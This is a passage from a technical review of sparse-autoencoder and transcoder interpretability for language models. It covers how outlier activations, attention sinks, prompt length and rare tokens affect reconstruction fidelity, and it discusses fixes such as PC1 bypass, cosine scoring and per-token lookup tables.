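Bypass also makes the important features more reproducible. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the loss rises when they set one to zero, and checked whether the top 50 had close matches in dictionaries trained from other random starting points. In GPT-2's standard dictionaries only 5.5% did, against 47% of all features. With bypass, 73% of the top 50 had a match. In Qwen the share went from 6% to 99.5%. (Bypass has a similar effect on crosscoders.)

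The cause is that many different sets of features can add up to the same PC1 component. Take a direction $u$ perpendicular to $v_1$ and two features

$$d_\pm = \cos\theta\, v_1 \pm \sin\theta\, u$$

If both features are active with strength $a/(2\cos\theta)$, their $u$ parts cancel and the sum is exactly $a\,v_1$. Any angle and any choice of $u$ works equally well, so each training run produces its own set. Setting one feature to zero leaves an error of length $a/(2\cos\theta)$. With $a = 3{,}000$ and an angle of 60 degrees, the error is 3,000 units, the length of the whole component, so the feature looks extremely important even though it has no meaning on its own.

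Delisle and Tan confirmed that cancellation matters in practice. They removed only the parts of the top features that lie outside PC1, which left the PC1 reconstruction unchanged, and this reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage in four models.

One of Delisle and Tan's control experiments also helps show where the reconstruction error at the first position does its harm, a question that OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries left open. When they left the first token's own prediction out of the ranking, the share of GPT-2's top 50 features with a match rose from 5.5% to 70% without retraining. The features that share the PC1 component had therefore topped the list mainly because of their effect on that one prediction. This supports the idea that a moderate error at GPT-2's first position mostly hurts the prediction made there, whereas a complete failure, as in the filtered dictionaries, hurts predictions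 throughout the text.

Bypass reduces interpretability. The component $c$ comes from the true activation, so the dictionary doesn't explain it and a splice test can't detect an error in it. How much this matters depends on what a researcher is studying. In eight models, removing PC1 changed the accuracy of simple classifiers for topic, sentiment and emotion by at most 0.2 percentage points. But in Gemma-2-9B, a linear fit to the full activation explained 97% of the variation in a token's (log) position, compared with 68% without PC1.

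### Scoring features by angle instead of length

Bypass deals with one direction. *Size Doesn't Matter*, a spotlight paper at an ICML 2026 workshop, changes how the encoder treats length in general. The usual inner product is the vector's length times the cosine of its angle to the feature (for a feature of unit length). The cosine-scored SAE puts a learned exponent on the length:

$$s_i(x) = e^{b}\,\|x_c\|^{a}\cos(x_c, w_i) + b_{\mathrm{enc},i}$$

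Here $x_c$ is the activation after subtracting the decoder's bias, $w_i$ is the feature's encoder direction, and $a$ and $b$ are learned. When $a = 1$, the expression equals the ordinary inner product up to a constant factor, and when $a = 0$, length has no effect. The parameter $a$ starts at 0, and training can move it toward 1 if length is useful.

On layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, a single shared exponent settled at about 0.26. When each feature had its own exponent, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5. If two tokens with lengths 100 and 3,000 are at the same angle to a feature, the inner product scores the longer one 30 times as high, ignoring the bias term. An exponent of 0.26 reduces that ratio to 2.4, and an exponent of 0.08 reduces it to 1.3.

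That difference matters most for the BatchTopK variant. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* applied the limit on active features to the whole batch instead of to each token, so a dictionary limited to an average of 80 active features per token can use more on some tokens and fewer on others. Because all tokens in the batch share one limit, a token with a very long vector can take up far more features than the average. Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues, in *Distribution-aware feature selection for SAEs*, describe a related "activation lottery", in which a few features with very large values crowd out more informative ones.

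The cosine score greatly reduces this competition by length. About 87% of the standard dictionary's live features had no counterpart in the cosine dictionary, and 86% of these unmatched features' activations fell on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors. The cosine dictionary's unmatched features spread their activations over all four quarters.

Single features also detected concepts much better in the dictionary with one exponent per feature. Over eight classification datasets, the best single feature averaged 66.7% accuracy with the standard dictionary and 81.3% with this version. The standard dictionary did better only on sentiment.

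Overall fidelity didn't change, however. Both kinds of dictionary explain about 77% of the variance, and their scores for preserving the model's predictions agree to within 0.001. Cosine scoring therefore mainly improves what the features represent. In this test, it didn't reduce the average increase in loss when reconstructions are spliced into the model.

The reported scores for long vectors do differ. On the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors, *Size Doesn't Matter* reports variance explained of −184 for the standard dictionary and +0.25 to +0.33 for the cosine versions. The standard dictionary's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the inputs. An independently trained reference SAE scored −136.

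These numbers are hard to reconcile with the overall FVU of 0.23. A reconstruction 9.5 times as long as the original vector has a squared error at least 72 times the vector's squared length. If every token in the longest quarter had an error this large, overall FVU would be at least 18. The paper notes that the variance within that quarter is small, but that doesn't resolve the discrepancy. The two figures probably come from different samples or different ways of averaging, so the failure may well be real, but its size is uncertain.

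The longest quarter is also a much broader group than the outliers, which made up 0.8% of tokens at the same layer of Qwen3-8B-Base in the test of Qwen-Scope. Most tokens in the longest quarter are therefore ordinary ones with somewhat above-average norms, so the result doesn't measure how well a cosine-scored SAE reconstructs a sink.

The problem may be only partly specific to BatchTopK. The ICML abstract of *Size Doesn't Matter* describes high-norm tokens taking slots under that method, but the full paper also found gains of 5 to 7 percentage points with a separate limit for each token, and 12 to 14 with another selection method. The gain with per-token limits is a bit puzzling, because within one token a longer vector multiplies every feature's inner product by the same factor, so apart from the biases it can't change which features rank highest. The paper suggests that the lengths of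 the encoder's rows also distort the ranking, and the cosine score normalizes those too. The smaller gain with per-token limits would fit the view that competition between tokens accounts for a good part of the effect under BatchTopK.

In the paper, changing the score closed far more of the gap in concept detection than changing the loss did. Reweighting the standard loss so that long and short vectors had equal influence on training closed only 2% to 7% of the gap. That agrees with Delisle and Tan's finding that removing the outliers from training does little for ordinary tokens, although the two papers measure different things.

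The advantage is smaller in Gemma-2-2B (3.4 points), and it disappears at deep layers in models that use LayerNorm, an older kind of normalization that also subtracts the average coordinate. The cosine dictionaries also lost more accuracy than the standard ones when trained on vectors with randomly altered lengths. JumpReLU dictionaries, which include those in Gemma Scope, remain untested, as do instruction-tuned models, which include most of the chat models that people study.

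## Transcoder replacement models on short prompts

The splice measurements so far come from replacing activations at one layer and averaging the degradation over many texts. In circuit tracing, a researcher instead takes one prompt, often shorter than twenty tokens, and tries to explain the model's next word using transcoders at every layer. One badly reconstructed token can then be a tenth of the prompt, and it can add a new error at each layer.

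### Full and local replacement models

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). It involves two replacement models that are easy to confuse.

In the full replacement model, a transcoder takes the place of every MLP block and receives whatever the earlier layers produced. Let $x_\ell$ be the input to MLP block $\ell$ in the original model, $\tilde x_\ell$ the corresponding input in the replacement model, and $T_\ell$ the transcoder. Its error on the correct input is $e_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(x_\ell) - T_\ell(x_\ell)$. The block's output then differs from the original by

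$$T_\ell(\tilde x_\ell)-\mathrm{MLP}_\ell(x_\ell) = \big[T_\ell(\tilde x_\ell)-T_\ell(x_\ell)\big] - e_\ell$$

The last term is the transcoder's own error. The term in brackets is its response to an input that earlier errors have changed, which is how errors build up. Suppose each of 26 layers added an error of the same size, and later layers neither amplified nor shrank it. The total would be about five times one layer's error if the errors were independent, and 26 times if they all pointed the same way.

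The local replacement model is built for a single prompt. The researcher runs the original model on that prompt, stores $e_\ell$ for every layer and position, and adds it to the transcoder's output:

$$T_\ell(x_\ell) + e_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(x_\ell)$$

The first block's input is correct, so its output is too. The second block therefore also gets the correct input, and so on up to the final prediction. The local model is exact by construction, apart from rounding, however bad the transcoders are. Even transcoders that always returned zero would give the same prediction, because the error terms would supply the full MLP outputs.

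Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, also freeze the attention patterns and normalization terms when they trace circuits, which makes the path from one feature to the next linear. With attention frozen, an error at an attention sink can no longer shift attention to other tokens, so a bad reconstruction has one less way to show up.

The full replacement model has no error term to correct a transcoder's mistakes. If a transcoder failed to write the PC1 direction at Llama-3.1-8B's first position, it could do about as much damage as removing that direction from the early MLP block did. In the local replacement model, the error term would restore the direction and the prediction wouldn't change.

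The local model is also exact only on the unmodified prompt. Suppose an MLP computes $x^2$ and its transcoder computes $2x$. At $x=3$ the MLP returns 9 and the transcoder returns 6, so the stored error is 3 and the local model is exact. If an experiment then changes $x$ to 4, the MLP returns 16 but the local model returns 8 + 3 = 11. The error term corrects the transcoder's output at $x=3$ but not its slope, so it doesn't correct the circuit's edges, which are slopes.

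Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured the cosine between the Jacobian of the MLP (the matrix of its slopes) and that of the transcoder. For layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine was only about 0.3. They excluded the first three positions of each text, so the start token doesn't explain the low value.

### Error nodes in the attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how the local model arrives at a prediction. Its nodes are the token embeddings, the active features, the possible next tokens, and one error node for each layer and position. The edge from a feature $s$, with activation $a_s$ and decoder direction $d_s$, to a later feature $f$, with encoder direction $w_f$, has the weight

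$$A_{s\to f} = a_s\, w_f^\top J\, d_s$$

where $J$ is the frozen linear map between the two places. An error node has edges of the same form, with its stored vector $e$ in place of $a_s d_s$. Because everything is linear, the incoming edges and the constant bias terms add up to the target's input.

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. The stored error is a constant, so the graph doesn't show where it came from. If much of a prediction traces back to error nodes, the graph explains little of that prediction even though it is numerically exact.

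The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens through features, rather than starting at error nodes. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's graphs for one Gemma 3 1B transcoder, the median score was 0.62, so errors typically supplied about 38% of the influence. Shabalin and Piotrowski had selected prompts that the original model predicted correctly, so these weren't unusually hard.

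The sink's share of this is hard to guess. A transcoder usually reads the normalized input of its MLP block, where a high-norm token's vector is no longer than any other token's. The transcoder therefore avoids having to extrapolate to longer vectors, which made the norm-filtered SAEs fail, although the sink's normalized vector still points in an unusual direction. The extreme values appear in the MLP's output only at the few layers that write or cancel them, near the beginning and end of the network. If a transcoder fails to reconstruct them at those layers, it leaves a huge error node at the sink.

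The sink's error node may still have small edges. Later blocks divide the sink's vector by its large norm, and many heads copy little from it because its value vector is short. The sink mainly serves to attract attention, and the graph omits this effect because the attention patterns are frozen. A small edge from the error node is therefore poor evidence that the full replacement model could work without reconstructing the sink correctly.

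### Three treatments of the first position

The start token's activation at each layer is the same in every prompt, so explaining it adds little to a graph. A tool can treat the position like any other, switch off the features there so that the error node contains the whole MLP output, or remove both the features and the error nodes from the graph while keeping the original output in the model's run.

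All three treatments give the same prediction but different graphs. Suppose a target feature receives 10 units of input: 4 from features at ordinary tokens, 2 from error nodes at ordinary tokens and 4 from the MLP outputs at the start token. Suppose the transcoder never trained on start tokens, so its features there contribute 9 units and the error node must cancel 5 of them. The last column counts edges by absolute size.

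| Treatment of the start token | Features there | Error there | Share of input from errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like any other position | 9 | −5 | 35% |
| Features off, error kept | 0 | 4 | 60% |
| Features and error both removed | 0 | 0 | 33% |

In the first row, the graph contains a large feature contribution that has no meaning. The second row shows that the transcoder explains nothing at that position, which gives it the worst score. The third row gets the best score because it omits 4 of the 10 units, so its edges add up to only 6. This omission can be reasonable when the 4 units are a constant, but a reader comparing replacement scores needs to know about it.

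How a graph treats the first position depends on the tool and its settings, which a user can look up in the code for the version that produced the graph. The user can also check whether the edges into a feature and the biases add up to the feature's input. If they don't, the graph is missing something, probably nodes at the first position.

Mao et al. and Shabalin and Piotrowski used Gemma 3 transcoders from Gemma Scope 2, which presumably left start tokens out of training, as its predecessor did. If a transcoder was trained without start tokens, the features it activates there should not be interpreted. Other releases need to be checked individually, because a transcoder can reconstruct ordinary text well whether or not its training data included first positions.

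Qwen models have no start token to exclude. In the prompt "Paris is the capital of", the first token is the subject of the sentence, and the MLP blocks at that position may well retrieve facts about Paris. Removing the position from the graph could remove the computation the researcher wants to find, but keeping it means relying on a transcoder at a high-norm token. Putting neutral text before "Paris" would avoid this problem, though it would change the prompt.

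### Why prompt length matters

One start token makes up about 0.1% of a 1,024-token evaluation text and 10% of a ten-token prompt. If a dictionary has a relative error of 25% on ordinary tokens and 350% on the start token, the average error, with every token weighted equally, is 57.5% on the short prompt. On the long text it is 25.3%, which is too close to 25% to reveal the large error on the start token.

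FVU behaves differently because it weights tokens by their variance. If only the length of the text changes in the earlier 128-token example, the dictionary that never trained on sinks has an FVU of 48% at 1,024 tokens and 50% at ten, since the sink already dominates the variance in the long text. For the dictionary that reconstructs the sink well, the same change lowers FVU from 2.4% to 0.1%. A shorter prompt can therefore make the total FVU much lower without any improvement on ordinary words.

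A longer prompt doesn't reduce the harm that a poorly reconstructed start token does to a prediction. In circuit tracing, the prediction of interest is usually at the last token, which attends to the start token as a sink whether the prompt has ten tokens or a thousand. If the loss increase from splicing in reconstructions was measured with the start token's original activation left in place, it therefore doesn't apply to a full replacement model, whatever the prompt's length.

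Delisle and Tan measured the effect of length on a released SAE for layer 6 of Pythia-160M, which has 32,768 features and allows 32 to be active. They scored about 100,000 tokens in each condition.

| Context length | Tokens scored | PC1 share | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | All | 87.6% | 2.4% | 19.4% |
| 128 | First position left out | 80.0% | 4.0% | 20.3% |
| 512 | All | 66.6% | 6.3% | 18.9% |
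| 512 | First position left out | 55.0% | 8.6% | 19.1% |
| 2,049 | All | 33.0% | 11.9% | 17.8% |
| 2,049 | Separators left out | 31.6% | 12.2% | 17.8% |

Total FVU rises fivefold from the shortest contexts to the longest, while content FVU stays between 18% and 20%. This may be because PC1's share of the variance shrinks as contexts get longer. The variance along PC1 is 7.1 times that of all other directions combined at 128 tokens, 2.0 times at 512 and 0.5 times at 2,049. Each fourfold increase in length divides this ratio by roughly four, as expected if every context contains about the same number of outliers.

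The tokenization also differs. The shorter chunks are separate texts without an added BOS token, while the 2,049-token contexts are documents joined by end-of-sequence separators. Excluding the separators from the score barely changes it, but they could still affect nearby activations. Because the fourfold pattern is regular, length is the most likely main cause.

The first position accounts for only about 43% of the PC1 variance in the 128-token chunks, so excluding it doesn't solve the problem for this model. Each context contributes as much PC1 variance as roughly 900 tokens contribute in the other directions. Extrapolating to a ten-token prompt gives a total FVU of about 0.2% if all the outliers fall within the first ten tokens, and about 0.5% if only the one at the first position does. In either case, the SAE would miss about a fifth of the content.

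These figures are for the residual stream and don't apply directly to transcoders. For a transcoder, the same distortion should be strongest at the layers where the MLP writes or cancels the massive activations. At other layers, the MLP's output at the sink may have an ordinary norm, in which case prompt length should affect FVU much less.

### Reconstruction and replacement come apart

Shabalin and Piotrowski draw a distinction that the word "fidelity" tends to blur. Reconstruction is how closely a transcoder's output matches the MLP's output, as measured by FVU. Replacement is how closely the whole replacement model matches the original model's predictions, as measured by KL divergence or by how often the two agree on the most likely token. (They count the replacement score as a measure of reconstruction, despite its name.)

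One experiment tested whether transcoders are better than the MLP's own neurons, keeping only the 32, 64 or 128 neurons with the largest activations at each token and setting the rest to zero. Used as they are, the pruned neurons do badly, with high KL divergence and an FVU above 1 on Gemma 3 4B. Ameisen and colleagues had also found that neurons did worse than transcoders on both measures.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained one linear map per layer to correct the pruned output, using 10,000 steps on short web texts. This brought KL divergence below that of the transcoders, but FVU remained substantially higher. Adding a direct connection from the layer's input, and then a separate correction for each neuron, improved FVU further but not KL. The same pattern appeared in other Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not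 affect the model's behaviour.

The ordering is convincing evidence that FVU can't substitute for a replacement test. The conclusion about transcoders is weaker because the training objective for the linear maps included KL divergence, whereas people normally train transcoders on reconstruction alone. Briefly tuning the transcoders the same way would make the comparison fairer and might lower their KL too.

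An average KL can also hide structure that matters on particular prompts. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security", in Gemma 3 4B. They chose the best single feature for each phrase and looked at the text that activated it most strongly. This text contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases for a Gemma Scope 2 transcoder, but almost never for neurons. Any one phrase is rare, so representing it well barely lowers the average KL, but a researcher studying a prompt about social security would want that feature.

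The evaluation discards positions 0 and 1. As with Gemma Scope, it isn't clear whether the original outputs were kept at those positions, so the reported KL may or may not include the damage that a badly reconstructed attention sink does to later tokens. For plots in the same paper of how neurons and transcoder features activate together, Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the first eight positions because these produced extreme negative activations.

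These rules remove little from a long text, but the attribution graphs use prompts of 8 to 20 tokens, and the rules would cover a good part of a prompt that short.

| Measurement | Leading positions dropped | Share of a 128-token text | Share of an 8–20-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FVU and KL divergence | 2 | 1.6% | 10–25% |
| Agreement of slopes | 3 | 2.3% | 15–38% |
| Joint activation of neurons and features | 8 | 6.3% | 40–100% |

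The last row is the most worrying for short prompts. If values are extreme over the first eight positions, unusual activations in Gemma 3 aren't confined to the start token, which fits the persistent gap between total and content FVU in Gemma Scope 2. The plots would exclude every token of an eight-token prompt. But the caption doesn't give the size of the effect at each position, and the cutoff could be a cautious response to one or two bad positions.

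The options also rank differently in graphs and in replacement tests. At 10 to 100 active features per token, the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders have higher replacement scores than pruned neurons, but the corrected neurons have lower KL. A graph can therefore look more complete even though its full replacement model is less faithful.

### Fidelity at a single prediction

Mao and colleagues do report fidelity for the kind of prompt they use. They study agent memory, in which a language model saves facts from a conversation and retrieves them later. They trace three operations, each in its own prompt: Write extracts a fact; Manage decides whether to add, update or delete a fact, or leave it unchanged; and Read answers a question from memory. Each prompt ends partway through a structured answer, so that the next token is the one they want to examine.

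The reported top-1 fidelity for Qwen-3 0.6B, which has 28 layers, is 98.7%. Top-1 fidelity is how often the replacement model and the original choose the same most likely token. The significance of this figure depends on whether the replacement model included error terms. With every error term in place, agreement should be close to 100% even if the transcoders are useless. Without them, 98.7% would be a strong result for 28 transcoders in a row, particularly if the model also recomputed its attention.

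Top-1 agreement is a coarse measure. If the original model gives the right token a probability of 95% and the replacement gives it 55%, with a single alternative taking the rest, the two agree on the top token even though the KL divergence between them is about 0.41 nats. The prompts also make agreement easier, because only four actions are valid after the opening of a Manage answer. And a score at one position doesn't cover the rest of the prompt, where a transcoder could be wrong about tokens that a different question would depend on.

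This matters for one of the study's main findings, Mao and colleagues' inference that small models develop circuits for routing memories before circuits for the content of those memories. To test a circuit, they set its ten most important features to zero and compared the change in the answer's probability with the change from zeroing random active features in the same layers. In Qwen-3 0.6B, the difference was 0.259 for Manage but 0.004 for Write and 0.012 for Read, neither distinguishable from zero. In the 4B model, all three differences were large.

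They note that the Write and Read signals are missing despite the high fidelity, and even though the 0.6B model answers 34% of the questions correctly. But high fidelity can't rule out that the transcoders missed the relevant computation. If the error nodes at 0.6B contain much of the content, the prediction can still be right while zeroing features has no effect. The random features don't control for this, since they come from the same transcoders. Zeroing the error nodes would test this more directly.

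The content may also be spread over more than ten features. In the 8B model, the difference for Write grew from 0.224 with ten features to 0.358 with a hundred, although in the 4B model it hardly changed after twenty. Mao and colleagues define "no detectable signal" as no detectable contribution within the MLP pathway they traced, and they list imperfect transcoders among their limitations. The order of emergence also appeared in Gemma 3 with different transcoders, so it is less likely to be an accident of one transcoder collection. This doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that transcoders for very small models generally capture content poorly.

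### Crosscoders and a shared outlier direction

Per-layer transcoders treat each layer separately. Some circuit-tracing work uses cross-layer transcoders, whose features write to several later layers. Crosscoders also share features across activations, so outliers in one activation can affect how well the dictionary reconstructs the others.

Delisle and Tan tested this on Pythia-1.4B, using a crosscoder with 8,192 features trained on about three million tokens. Its encoder took two activation vectors for the same token as input, and its decoder reconstructed both. They then repeated the training with PC1 bypass, which routes the PC1 component of each activation around the dictionary. The last two columns give the share of the 50 most important features that had a close match in a crosscoder trained from a different random starting point.

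| Pair of activations | Content FVU, standard | Content FVU, bypass | Top 50 matched, standard | Top 50 matched, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of layer 12 | 36.6% | 27.5% | 2.7% | 91.3% |
| Same, with PC1 doubled in one copy | 44.5% | 30.5% | 3.7% | 83.0% |
| Layers 12 and 16 | 35.0% | 27.4% | 2.7% | 93.0% |
| Layer 12, midway through training and at the end | 35.6% | 28.3% | 2.7% | 93.0% |

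Bypass lowers content error by 21% to 31% for crosscoders but by less than 2% for ordinary SAEs on the same model, so the outlier direction seems to affect crosscoders far more. This is odd given the first row, where the crosscoder reconstructs two identical copies. That is no harder than reconstructing one, because any SAE becomes a crosscoder if its decoder writes the same vector twice. Yet the crosscoder missed 36.6% of the content, while the standard SAE for this layer missed about 22%.

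The extra error must therefore come from training. The crosscoders trained on fewer tokens, and Delisle and Tan rescaled their inputs by average length. Outliers inflate that average, so the rescaled inputs for ordinary tokens are very short. Either difference could contribute, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

The second row is the most useful for comparing models. The two copies have the same content and differ only in the size of one component, yet content error is 22% higher than for identical copies. Researchers use crosscoders to see what changed between two versions of a model. If further training changes the size of the massive activations, a standard crosscoder may reconstruct everything else less accurately, even if nothing else changed. Removing PC1 with the bypass lowers the increase to 11%.

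## Rare tokens and the per-token lookup table

A dictionary can also fail on a token because that token rarely appeared in the training text, even if its vector has a normal length. Few researchers have tried to measure the error on such tokens.

### How frequency enters the training loss

In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) trace the problem to the distribution of n-grams, or runs of n consecutive tokens. In each training text, the first activation after BOS depends only on BOS and one token, the next also depends on a second token, and so on. Each n-gram therefore appears in the training activations as often as it does in the corpus. In OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, many n-grams are more than a million times as common as an arbitrary one.

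The imbalance continues past the first few positions because a token's activation depends mostly on the text just before it. When Dooms and Wilhelm kept only the last three tokens of a text, GPT-2 small's activations stayed close to the originals at every layer.

*Beyond Token Scale* (2026), which argues that token-level SAEs favour surface features, describes a typical loss that gives every position equal weight. A vocabulary item's total weight is then its frequency. Suppose the dictionary has one spare feature, which could remove 0.3 units of squared error from each occurrence of a word that makes up a thousandth of the text, or 1 unit from each occurrence of a one-in-a-million word. Using it for the common word lowers the average loss by 0.0003, which is 300 times the reduction of 0.000001 from using it for the rare word.

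Dooms and Wilhelm found that the most common tokens occupy a whole feature, while less common ones share a feature with tokens of similar meaning. Sharing costs less error than one might expect. Take ten rare words whose vectors have length one, with a cosine of 0.8 between every pair. A single feature pointing along their average captures

$$\cos^2 = \frac{1 + 9 \times 0.8}{10} = 82\%$$

of each vector's squared length. The remaining error of 18% is about the average for one of OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries. But all ten words now have the same code, and someone reading the features can't tell which of them was in the prompt.

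### Error and frequency in GPT-2

Dooms and Wilhelm tested this on RES-JB, a widely used set of SAEs for GPT-2 small's residual stream. They ran tokens from the vocabulary through the model one at a time, each directly after BOS, and compared each token's reconstruction error with its frequency in OpenWebText. At layers 5, 8 and 11, more frequent tokens tended to have lower squared error.

Common n-grams also activated fewer features. More active features usually mean less error, but here the rare tokens had both more active features and more error. This would make sense if common tokens have one or two dedicated features, while rare tokens are reconstructed from a mixture of features meant for other things.

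Reconstruction error also fell with frequency among the 92,000 most common token pairs, but the relation was weaker than for single tokens. The best-reconstructed pairs included "of the" and "in the". Dooms and Wilhelm suggest that the effect is smaller because common pairs consist of common tokens, which the dictionary already reconstructs well.

They estimate that 35% to 45% of the features reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. Those shares depend heavily on the criterion. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, looked for features whose strongest activations fall mostly on one word. Among about 295,000 RES-JB features across all layers, they found only 364, nearly all in the first layer. Allowing word fragments raised the count to 4,227. The two papers probably disagree because a feature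 can respond strongly to a lone token while also responding to many other things.

Cho and colleagues also found that about two thirds of these features belonged to words ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 by frequency. At most a third belonged to the thousand most common words and words beyond rank 10,000 combined, although the latter make up about 80% of GPT-2's vocabulary. The detection method may explain part of the shortage among very rare words. A feature qualified only if one word and its variants filled at least 12 of its 20 strongest activations, and a very rare word may not occur 12 times in the text they searched.

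In 178 of 208 layer tests, Cho and colleagues found that deleting these features lowered the model's score for the corresponding word significantly more than deleting comparable features did. If a rare word has no feature of its own, the information that identifies it must be spread over shared features or end up in the reconstruction error.

The frequency-error relation is good evidence that the dictionary reconstructs rare tokens less accurately, but it doesn't show that the dictionary's training text is the only reason. Dooms and Wilhelm plotted squared error without dividing by the vector's length, so rare tokens would have larger errors if their vectors were longer. GPT-2 may also represent rare words differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier findings that weight decay, which pulls a model's weights toward zero during training, affects rare tokens disproportionately,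 and that GPT-2 and Pythia process rare tokens in a distributed way. Retraining the same dictionary on text with evened-out token frequencies would separate these causes, but Dooms and Wilhelm don't report doing this.

### Single tokens and running text

Dooms and Wilhelm put BOS before each token because a token on its own would probably become a sink, and the test would then measure how well the dictionary reconstructs sinks. Putting a randomly chosen token in front instead also brings the token's vector closer to those in running text, but BOS works best in Gemma models.

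The position right after BOS is still a special case, because each training text has only one. Dooms and Wilhelm's dictionaries were trained on about 300 million tokens, in roughly 1.2 million texts of 256 tokens each. A one-in-a-million word would appear about 300 times in that data, but only about once right after BOS. The test therefore examines rare words in the position where the dictionary has had the least training on them.

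In running text, the activation at a rare word also contains information from the surrounding sentence, most of it probably about common things that the dictionary reconstructs well. The relative error could then be lower than in the test, even if the dictionary does just as poorly at reconstructing the part that identifies the word.

The result may carry over to running text. Dooms and Wilhelm compared activations from running text with the activations of every vocabulary item after BOS. In more than 20% of cases, the closest match was the token at that position or a near-identical one, even though Gemma 2B's vocabulary has about 256,000 items. An error in a token's isolated vector should therefore often matter in a sentence too. The comparison doesn't measure how steeply error rises with rarity in sentences.

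### A learned vector for each vocabulary item

Dooms and Wilhelm's remedy is a lookup table with one learned vector for every item in the vocabulary. The encoder doesn't change. The decoder adds the current token's vector to the usual reconstruction:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + Dz + W_{\mathrm{lookup}}(t)$$

where $t$ is the token at that position. Suppose a word's activation right after BOS is (8, 2, 0), and in some sentence it is (9, 2, 3), which has a squared length of 94. If the table supplies (8, 2, 0), the features only have to add (1, 0, 3), with a squared length of 10. They no longer need to represent which word it is and can describe what the sentence has added.

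Each row of the table starts as its token's activation after BOS, multiplied by a factor $\alpha$, and the encoder's starting weights are scaled by $1-\alpha$ to balance it. Dooms and Wilhelm found that $\alpha = 0.5$ worked well. In the example, the row starts at (4, 1, 0) and leaves a remainder with a squared length of 35. Training can then improve the row, but only when its token appears, so Dooms and Wilhelm gave the table a learning rate up to 100 times that of the rest of the dictionary.

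At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, dictionaries with the lookup table reconstructed as well as ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active features. Across layers 5 to 11, they reached the ordinary dictionaries' final scores 6 to 10 times faster. Dooms and Wilhelm also tried Pythia-1.4B, with 50 active features per token. The next table shows how much the model's loss increased when reconstructions were spliced in, as a percentage of its original loss.

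| Layer of Pythia-1.4B | Ordinary TopK SAE | With lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| 16 | 8.1% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 15.5% | 12.1% |

These dictionaries were trained on only 70 million tokens, and Dooms and Wilhelm call them undertrained. Since the table starts with useful values, some of its advantage could fade with longer training, though they saw no sign of the ordinary dictionaries catching up.

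The features also seem to become more interesting. In a blind comparison of 20 features per dictionary, the average complexity score of TopK features rose from 1.7 to 3.0 on a scale where 1 means a single token and 5 means a deep semantic pattern. Dooms and Wilhelm acknowledge that this is a small sample.

None of this shows that rare tokens benefit. The scores are averages over running text, so they mostly reflect common tokens, and Dooms and Wilhelm don't repeat their frequency test with the new dictionaries. The lookup table does give each rare token its own vector, which an ordinary dictionary would probably never do. But that vector gets few updates and may stay close to its starting value, leaving the shared features to reconstruct much of what it misses.

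The table roughly doubles the memory that a dictionary of typical size needs. If memory is limited, Dooms and Wilhelm suggest keeping only the most common tokens in the table. That would remove the entries for rare tokens, which the features represent worst.

The table also gives a token the same vector at every position, even though in some models the first period in a text is a sink and later periods are not. The lookup vector, like the component that PC1 bypass restores, reaches the reconstruction without passing through the sparse code. It is easy to interpret because it depends only on which token is present, but a fair comparison should count it as one more active feature.

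### From rare words to rare subjects

A subject can be rare in the training text even when most of its words are common. Lieberum and colleagues tested Gemma Scope on different parts of the Pile, a text collection drawn from many sources, by measuring how much the language model's loss rose when the dictionaries' reconstructions replaced its activations. The loss rose least on DeepMind's mathematics exercises and most on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. They suspect that the exercises are easy because they are so formulaic, and that Europarl is hard because the dictionaries were trained mostly on English text.

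Splice cost depends on how predictable the text is as well as on the reconstruction, so a low value on formulaic exercises doesn't prove that the dictionary represents mathematics well. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, measured reconstruction directly. They trained an SAE on English educational web pages, using layer 24 of Qwen-2.5-7B and an average of 50 active features, then scored it on other kinds of text. The last column shows the score after they added a small second dictionary for each kind of text.

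| Text | Variance explained | With second dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| General English web text | 71.9% | |
| UN debates | 69.3% | 77.4% |
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% |
| Dutch | 56.8% | 74.4% |
| German | 55.9% | 73.3% |
| Italian | 54.3% | 74.2% |
| Portuguese | 53.2% | 73.5% |
| Polish | 51.0% | 74.8% |
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% |
| Japanese | 34.8% | 69.5% |

Russian and Japanese, the two languages not written in the Latin alphabet, rank lowest, even though the dictionary activated slightly more features on them than on English. UN debates, which discuss a specialized subject in fairly ordinary English, lost less than three points, while chemistry lost almost 15. This suggests unfamiliar vocabulary matters more than an unfamiliar subject, though two English domains are weak evidence.

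On Russian text, the model's loss was 4.716 with the English-trained dictionary spliced in, and the second dictionary reduced it to 2.060. The unmodified model presumably does at least that well, so the English-trained dictionary alone must have added about 2.66 nats or more, enough to multiply perplexity by 14.

The second dictionary takes the same activation as input and learns to predict the first one's error. It has only 1,024 features, of which about five are active at a time, and adding it left the scores on general text almost unchanged. Since such a small addition recovers most of the loss, the missing content can't be inherently hard to represent sparsely. The first dictionary was probably just trained on too little of it. But the fix required a billion tokens for each kind of text, so it doesn't help with a word that is rare in every collection.

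A dictionary can reconstruct another language nearly as well as general text. Koriagin and colleagues also tested a Llama Scope dictionary, which explained 67.2% of the variance on general text and 65.7% on Russian, but only 55.1% on chemistry. The two dictionaries differ in both model and training text, so we can't say which difference explains Llama Scope's better score on Russian.

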